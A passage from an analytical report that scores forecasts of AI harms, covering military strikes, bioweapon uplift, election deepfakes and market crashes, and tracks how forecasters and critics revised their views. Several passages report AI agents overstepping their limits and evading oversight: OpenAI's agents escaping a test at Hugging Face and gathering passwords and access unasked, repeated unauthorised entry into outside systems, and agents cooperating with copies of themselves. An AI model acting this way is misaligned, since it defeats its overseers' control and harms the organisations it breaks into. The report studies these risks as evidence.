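| LEAP, 50 deaths or $100 billion by the end of 2050 | Unclear | Yes, if events before the survey count |
| Manifold, Carlini's question, 1,000 deaths or $1 billion within three days | No | No, but the toll moves up a bracket |
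| Metaculus, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion by the end of 2031 | No | No |

If the question resolved Yes, the 80% forecast on Metaculus would have a Brier score of 0.04, while a sceptic who had said 10% would have a much worse score of 0.81. The sceptic is currently slightly ahead on the same strike.

Manifold's question about 1,000 deaths by 2035 might meet its threshold under the current rules if its creator added up deaths across a war, as with deaths from automated cars. One well-sourced article that named AI as a primary cause of deaths in a long bombing campaign might then be enough.

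The LEAP panel answered its question about three months after the Minab strike. Its members ranked military systems among the more likely causes of a major harm event, but the Forecasting Research Institute's results imply only about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Anyone who thought Minab qualified would probably have expected another within five years. Most of the panel therefore seem to have regarded Minab as a human error, or to have been thinking of a disaster in which the AI's role was much clearer.

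## Biological attack, election disruption and market crashes: forecasts with little in the record

In the military cases, people dispute AI's role in deaths that certainly happened. Three other harms that forecasters warned about have hardly appeared in the record: an epidemic started with AI's help, an election result changed by AI fakes, and a financial crisis triggered by AI.

A predicted harm may be missing from the record because the forecast was wrong, its deadline has not passed, precautions worked, or the harm is hard to observe. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same forecast.

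### Forecasts of a biological attack

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei warned a US Senate subcommittee of grave threats to national security "over the next 2 to 3 years". Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply specialist knowledge that people could not find in textbooks or on Google. They found that it could help with some of the harder steps towards a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) said that extending the trend suggested "a substantial risk" that, without appropriate safeguards, AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

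Amodei forecast what AI would be able to do by July 2026 at the latest, not that anyone would carry out an attack. He gave no probability, and the forecast applied only if adequate safeguards were not in place.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

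| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA must screen orders | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 is now about five times their original estimate. But when the institute later asked 77 forecasters about a similar epidemic, their median estimate was still 0.3%. Either they gave the test less weight than the first group had, or many of them did not know that AI had passed it.

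### What a laboratory trial found

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, which a written test cannot show. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks related to making a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had AI models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with forecasts that the 77 forecasters had made in advance.

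| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With groups of roughly equal size, those results mean that about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. The trial is too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but a success rate of 27% would have meant about 20 people. The organisers had also obtained some models without their biological safeguards, so safeguards alone cannot explain why AI helped so little.

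The trial is good evidence that forecasters overestimated how much AI could help novices in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills novices lack, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. The forecasters expected only slow change, and their median forecast for the AI group in a 2030 repeat of the trial was 11%.

### Evidence of attempted misuse

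In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could lead to medicines or weapons. It banned the accounts it identified but did not claim the scientists meant harm. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic said the cases were not evidence that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. None of the five cases involved an attack or an outbreak.

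The cases offer some evidence that precautions work. In one, Anthropic's safeguards restricted a researcher to its weaker models, which the company judged had given limited help. But in others, the work went ahead largely unhindered, because someone developing a drug can ask the same question as someone developing a weapon. Anthropic was also assessing its own safeguards.

Amodei's forecast about capability looks partly right. Anthropic was confident that its models from 2025 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but it can no longer say the same of its latest ones. This falls well short of showing that AI can fill in every missing piece. The forecast is also harder to judge because it was conditional, and Anthropic and other companies did add safeguards.

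The lack of an AI-assisted epidemic so far is very weak evidence for or against the forecasts. The institute's question concerns 2028, and its probabilities are so low that everyone expected a year without such an epidemic. If 0.3% and 1.5% were rival estimates of the yearly risk, it would take about 90 years without an epidemic to favour the lower one by 3 to 1. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be impossible to miss, but investigators might never learn how it started or whether AI had helped.

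### Warnings about the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called false information the "most severe short-term risk the world faces" and warned that AI was making it worse. It was one of many organisations and news outlets that gave such warnings before that year's elections, but they seldom specified how many votes AI would have to change for the warnings to count as correct.

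Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the warnings against all 78 election deepfakes in a WIRED database. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters. Each of the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. In the United States, fakes made with ordinary editing or actors appeared seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

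Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the hard part of spreading a lie is reaching people who are willing to believe it, and that cheaper fakes don't help much. People had similar fears when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta released LLaMA in 2023, but Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no case in which anyone had traced large-scale persuasion of voters to such models.

They had predicted this outcome, which is to their credit but also gave them a stake in the answer. Their cost estimates show that AI was not necessary for these fakes, so the cases would fail a strict contribution rule. The estimates do not show whether any fake changed votes. A few hundred dollars is a small sum for one video, but 10,000 versions at that price would cost millions. The two also acknowledge that the database may have missed many cases.

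The Alan Turing Institute also found almost no evidence that AI had affected the 2024 European elections, according to VICE (2024). The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the main false stories in the last weeks of the US campaign, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about hurricane relief.

Precautions may explain part of this. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The recording took 20 minutes to make and cost $1. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the calls on that scale. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. On this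 account, fear of the consequences held people back more than the cost or quality of the fakes did.

### The 2026 midterms as a second test

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were much more willing to use AI. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) found that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. Ten days later, The New York Times put the spending at $137 million and attributed more than 80% of the ads to Republican campaigns and their allies, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). The $80 million and $137 million totals may differ because the two teams counted differently.

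Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not sway voters. Republicans lost heavily, and James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most often, won a Senate seat in Texas. His win rules out a decisive effect in that race, but the ads could still have lost him some votes.

A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes could sway opinion as effectively as genuine recordings, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This finding is compatible with the election results if genuine recordings also change few votes. Small effects are also hard to measure, since researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two randomly chosen groups to have a good chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in how people vote.

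Precautions are a less convincing explanation in 2026 than in 2024. At least 29 states had laws banning or limiting AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), but there was no federal rule and campaigns spent heavily anyway. After two rounds of elections, the forecast that AI fakes would decide major elections looks wrong so far.

A slow loss of trust would be much harder to detect. NPR (2024) quoted a description of "a general polluting of the information ecosystem", in which people give up trying to tell what is true. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people who see more artificial media may also care less about whether media is real or artificial. Surveys can measure a loss of trust, unlike vote counts, but Americans' trust in institutions was already falling,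 so a further fall would not show what AI had added.

### The forecast of a financial crisis

In October 2023, Gary Gensler, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said an AI-driven financial crisis within a decade was "nearly unavoidable" unless the government intervened. SiliconANGLE's *SEC chair Gary Gensler warns unregulated AI could lead to financial crisis* (2023) reports that Gensler thought the crisis could come as soon as the late 2020s, perhaps in the mortgage market or part of the stock market.

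The deadline is therefore October 2033, and three years without a crisis are almost no evidence against a forecast that placed the danger later. Officials still describe the danger as a possibility. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI trading agents could worsen price swings if they all reacted the same way (Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall of the bank's Financial Policy Committee added that such agents might collude, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

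Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI speculators could learn to start a price trend together and profit from the investors who follow it. These investors buy because prices are rising and sell because they are falling.

The State of AI Report predicts a much smaller event by 2027, in which a US regulator or exchange blames an unusual move in a share price on AI agents that ordinary investors use. A fall in technology shares caused by investors losing faith in AI companies would not fit this prediction or Gensler's, because both are about AI making trades.

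Precautions probably do not explain the lack of a crisis so far. Breeden said in 2026 that AI trading agents might require new regulation, which suggests that existing rules did not fully address the danger. The difficulty of detecting AI's role is a bigger problem, because a sudden crash can reverse within minutes and outsiders cannot tell from prices alone whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent placed an order.

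A crash would also be hard to classify. Suppose thousands of AI agents sell at once because prices are falling, each doing what its owner wanted. Together they cause a crash that people might have avoided, but no single agent has malfunctioned or is mainly to blame. Losses are hard to count too. A 1% fall in a $60 trillion stock market is a paper loss of $600 billion, which exceeds even a $200 billion threshold. Few people would call that a disaster if prices recovered within the hour, so question writers need to specify whether paper losses count.

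### When a warning leads to prevention

Amodei and Gensler both said what would happen if nobody acted. Amodei was asking the Senate for compulsory safety tests of new models, and Gensler was trying to build support for a rule the commission had proposed, according to The Washington Times (2023). A warning meant to persuade may be stronger than the speaker's best estimate. If the harm does not occur, the speaker can also credit precautions.

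Forecasters can reduce this problem by estimating the risk with and without a named safeguard. The experts in the epidemic study put the risk at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, so they expected the safeguards to remove about two-thirds of the risk. Researchers can't check that figure by counting epidemics, but they can test whether the safeguards stop novices in a laboratory and whether DNA sellers catch suspicious orders.

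The table lists evidence that would favour each explanation once a deadline has passed.

| | The forecast was wrong | Precautions worked | The harm is hard to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Novices get little help from the newest models even without safeguards | Novices do much better without safeguards than with them, and police find plots that safeguards stopped | Investigators trace an unexplained outbreak to people who relied on AI |
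| Elections | Very large experiments find that deepfakes change almost no votes | Deceptive ads are rarer in states that restrict them than in similar states that do not | People randomly assigned to see more deepfakes lose trust in genuine news |
| Financial crisis | AI agents do much of the trading through several shocks without making them worse | Trading halts or new rules stop a sell-off that AI agents began | Order records show that AI agents caused a crash that people had blamed on something else |

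Independent researchers could run the election experiments and the laboratory trials now. AI companies, police forces and financial regulators hold most of the other evidence, and they would have to publish it before anyone else could judge the forecasts.

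## Whether forecasters, researchers and sceptics changed their estimates

Forecasting sites and expert panels publish probabilities, so anyone can compare old and new figures and look at what happened in between. Changes in the views of well-known researchers and critics are harder to track, because most give no probability or only one.

### Forecasting sites

The table's last column shows what each earlier forecast would have become if the risk were constant, no disaster had happened and nobody had learned anything new. If a later forecast is above that figure, forecasters grew more worried or did not lower their estimates as time passed.

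| Question | Earlier | Later | If only time had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 100 deaths or $1 billion by the end of 2031 | 80% (January 2025) | 80% (October 2025) | 76% |
| Metaculus, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion by the end of 2031 | 25% (December 2024) | 40% (October 2025) | 22% |
| Manifold, 100 deaths or $1 billion by the end of 2025 | 15% (April 2025) | 8% (October 2025) | 5% |
| The same, by the end of 2026 | 34% (April 2025) | 25% (October 2025) | 25% |
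| The same, by the end of 2030 | 71% (April 2025) | 71% (October 2025) | 68% |
| Manifold, loss of control costing over $100 million in 2026 | 22% (April 2026) | 25% (May 2026) | 20% |

The median forecast on the 1,000-death question changed most, rising from 25% to 40%, which doubles the implied annual risk from about 4% to 8%. But the original 37 Metaculus forecasters may not have changed their estimates at all. The number of forecasters grew to 41, and the middle half of the original forecasts ranged from 8% to 60%, so few of them can have been close to the median, and four newcomers with high estimates could have raised it a lot. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight.

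Five more forecasters answered the 100-death question, and the estimate did not change. This is consistent with a slight rise in concern, but also with most forecasters having stopped looking at the question.

On Manifold, traders mainly moved the danger to a later date. Between April and October, they raised the risk they assigned to 2027 from 11 percentage points to 20, while their total for 2030 stayed the same. Their probability for 2025 fell from 15% to 8%, but this doesn't show growing confidence that the year would be safe, because the passing of time alone should have lowered it to about 5%.

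These figures don't show how forecasters reacted to the most serious events of 2026. Five of the six rows end in October 2025. The probability on Manifold's loss-of-control question rose slightly in May 2026, when the question had three more traders, but that was before the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

A larger group of forecasters, on Metaculus, moved in the opposite direction. In October 2024, 384 forecasters gave a 30% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurred, a failure of AI would be the cause. By June 2026, there were 468 forecasters and the figure was 25%. This figure is AI's share of the total risk, so it can fall even if the estimated risk from AI stays the same. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3% and the chance of any other kind is 7%, AI's share is 30%. If the other risks then rise to 9%, for example because a major war looks more likely, AI's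 share falls to 25%.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the LEAP panel repeated one of its questions after nine months. Members placed AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

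| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

About 74% of people stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

The scale measures how much AI will matter, whether its effects are good or bad, so a higher level is not a forecast of more harm. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

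The panel's later answers about catastrophe suggest that its members' fears depend heavily on how fast AI improves. They considered disasters of any kind that would kill more than a tenth of humanity this century. The median expert attributed about 30% of that risk to AI if AI progress was slow and about two-thirds if it was rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Recent evidence points towards the rapid case. METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts who stand by their conditional answers should therefore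 have become more worried, even if no AI had harmed anyone in the meantime.

Some members of the LEAP panel already treated a capability as a warning sign. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2030. Those who expected it sooner cited Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

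### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better test, because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022.

Both groups badly underestimated how well AI would do on three tests for language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results.

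| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

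Across all the settled questions, people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk. The study therefore does not support the conclusion that the experts, who were more worried about AI and less wrong about its progress, are also more likely to be right about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

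The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they seem. All of them depended on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would probably be wrong about all four. None of the four was a harm, so a person could misjudge how well AI will do in mathematics and still be right that it will not kill anyone.

Still, anyone who thought the danger was low because they expected slow progress now has less reason to think so. Superforecasters seem to have learned from the surprise. In the tournament, they expected slower progress than the experts did. By 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP expected AI to succeed on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Their expected level on Silver's scale had also risen about twice as much as the experts' had. The superforecasters in the tournament and on LEAP may be different people, so this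 does not prove that any of them changed their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

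| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that ends humanity or its prospects | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

At the end, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many who had changed their estimates said the arguments were not the reason. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive does not explain it either, because both sides put the chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100 at about 90%.

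The worried participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

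The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to this question would narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

The average is small partly because an honest forecaster cannot expect to grow more worried whatever happens. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 20% thinks a Yes is 40% likely and would raise their estimate to 26% if it occurred. They must then lower it to 16% after a No, because 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20. People who would raise their estimate after either an accident or a quiet year are breaking this rule, as are people who would lower it after either.

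Most of the test questions close in 2030, and no event in the record clearly settles this one. The Hugging Face break-in comes closest, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and evaded oversight. For the question to resolve Yes, an evaluator would also have to find dangerous abilities of the kind it describes, which go beyond a single escape.

The sceptics had said in advance that real demonstrations would persuade them rather than theory, especially demonstrations of an AI seeking power in a harmful way. By that standard, they should have become somewhat more concerned when OpenAI's agents gathered passwords and access without being asked. Only a new survey of the same people could show whether they did.

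### The AI 2027 authors

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known recent scenario of an AI disaster. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and surpasses humans at everything by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings, a disaster and a more hopeful one. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and their co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they chose to tell a detailed story because it is more useful than a vague one, even though it is less likely to come true.

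The forecasters behind AI 2027 have revised their dates several times, moving them later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. Two months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved one of his median estimates from late 2029 to mid-2028. That estimate was for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. By August the forecasters' dates were slightly earlier again, and the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

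FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters contributed to the original project, described the same shift. Its forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025 and expected it to take longer. The scenario's authors moved towards that view during the year, then "snapped back" in early 2026.

These changes were caused by AI's capabilities and money, not accidents. Important evidence included how much AI speeds up programmers. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo assumed only 2 times, partly because a METR experiment had found a gain of just 4% to 20%, though METR thought its method understated the effect. The forecasters also considered AI companies' revenue and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

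The August figures are not quite comparable with the earlier ones. The forecasters now estimate when AI could reach each stage if only technical limits slowed it down. Some of them had already assumed this in their earlier estimates but others may not have, so part of the small change may come from the clearer question.

Their scenario did include one forecast about incidents. They predicted that by late 2025 AI products would no longer behave as badly as Microsoft's Bing chatbot had in 2023, or as Google's Gemini had when it told a user to die. They named one possible counterexample, in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". But users had partly encouraged this, and the forecast excluded behaviour that users prompted.

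In the scenario, AI misbehaves less in public while it becomes more dangerous. Someone who believes the scenario should not be reassured by a decline in embarrassing incidents, but also can't treat every new incident as confirmation, because such incidents are supposed to become rarer.

### Critics of the disaster forecasts

Among the critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the change of emphasis that is easiest to trace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they argued against treating AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI "transformative" and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly.

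This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because Narayanan and Kapoor had always counted transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They also still believe that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

They now plan regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, which most forecasts of explosive progress depend on. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they want society to get better at withstanding attacks and accidents instead of relying mainly on making each model safe.

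Their reasons concern capabilities and institutions, and they give no probability of disaster. That is consistent with their earlier argument that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, but it leaves no estimate of disaster to score. Their prediction that AI fakes would not decide elections has held up much better than one of their more specific forecasts, which is now in doubt. They had predicted that AI would not outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events for at least a decade. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, and fellow critics gave a 60% chance that it would do so by the end of November 2026. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 98% chance that an AI would beat a team of professional forecasters before 2030.

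The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, rejects the idea of an AI takeover for a different reason. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Most of the record does not test that claim, since a theft by North Korean hackers or a car crash is not evidence of what an AI would seek for itself. The Hugging Face case is more relevant because the agents sought access that nobody had told them to seek, but it is weak evidence against LeCun because they apparently sought it to pass a test.

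People who doubt AI's abilities can still fear the harm it will do. One example is Gary Marcus, who correctly predicted a chatbot-linked death. Later deaths seem to have strengthened his fear, but without a probability from him, nobody can say by how much.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents authors and others suing AI companies, wrote in 2024 that a disaster was much more likely to come from failed alignment than from a malicious AI like those in science fiction. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) judged that this prediction was "ripening", citing AI systems that had hacked their way out of their containers. He still considered most media stories about rogue AI unhelpful because they inspire fear without suggesting realistic policies.

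### Warnings about the coming year

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and OpenAI Foundation board member, put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that problems with AI alignment would stop members of the audience from living normally within a year. They might be dead, enslaved or suffering from the collateral damage.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, opened by claiming that the odds of a takeover over the next year or so might be a coin toss. Christiano's quoted words do not support that, because his coin toss had no deadline and referred to what would happen if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Wilkins also objected that someone who believed the warning would not stay on OpenAI's board. This is weak evidence about whether the estimate is right, since a worried person might stay to reduce the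 risk.

Christiano's 20% estimate is hard to compare with other forecasts because it has a deadline but no minimum level of harm. A long power cut caused by a runaway AI might qualify, though it would be far smaller than the catastrophes in most expert surveys. If nothing happens by November 2027, that will be only weak evidence against the estimate. Someone who had said 1% would have given that outcome a 99% chance, compared with Christiano's 80%, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.

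Company executives have reportedly begun to prepare for a disaster too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios in October 2026, described their plans. They feared that a major cyberattack using AI could disrupt banking, the internet, electricity or water, and people in the industry thought it could happen within 6 to 12 months, according to *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). That would be between April and October 2027.

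The executives' fear is less precise than a forecast. "Could" can mean a probability of 5% or 50%, and the accounts do not include what the same people expected a year earlier. The executives also have an interest in the outcome. Their companies were preparing for proposals such as compulsory emergency shutdown switches and trying to influence future laws. But planning takes time and money, so it is better evidence of real concern than a speech.

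The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a clearer account of a change of mind. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published that November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. This was a change in Patel's timeline for powerful AI, which matters for the danger but is not an estimate of it.

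### Should the record have made people less worried?

The best case for lower concern is that each level of AI ability has turned out to be less dangerous than a worried person in 2022 might have thought. AI improved much faster than forecasters expected that year, and more than a billion people now use it. If danger rises with ability and use, the world has already been exposed to more of it than they planned for. Yet no known AI malfunction has clearly passed even the 100-death or $1 billion threshold. AI agents entered outside systems without permission at least 11 times, with no known loss on that scale. Chatbots' answers to suicidal users improved, and AI fakes did not decide the elections that people feared for.

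This argument works best for systems like those already in use. It works less well for future systems that act for longer with less supervision, because their accidents may be of a different kind. It also leaves out the strikes in Gaza and Iran, because the malfunction rule excludes them.

The best argument for greater concern is how the agents behaved. By September 2026, companies had documented their own systems escaping their limits, cooperating with copies of themselves and ignoring signs of real harm, and OpenAI had missed weeks of warnings. For years before that, sceptics could say that such behaviour existed only in thought experiments. If AI is also improving faster than expected, there is less time to correct these weaknesses before the agents become more capable.

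Near misses should raise concern only if they were more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a worried forecaster gave a 75% chance that agents would break into an outside organisation on their own by now, and a sceptic gave 25%. The break-ins favour the worried forecaster by 3 to 1. The lack of a 100-death malfunction favours the sceptic by about 1.5 to 1, if the risk is constant. Together, they favour the worried forecaster by about 2 to 1. If the sceptic had given the break-ins a 50% chance, the two would cancel out.

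Few people wrote down what they expected, but Metaculus forecasters did. In December 2024 they gave a 5% chance that such a break-in would be reported within about three weeks. At a constant rate, that implies roughly a three-in-four chance within the 19 months it took. The break-ins were therefore no surprise to them and should have changed their estimates very little. The people with most reason to become more worried are those who thought an AI would never do such a thing unless told to.
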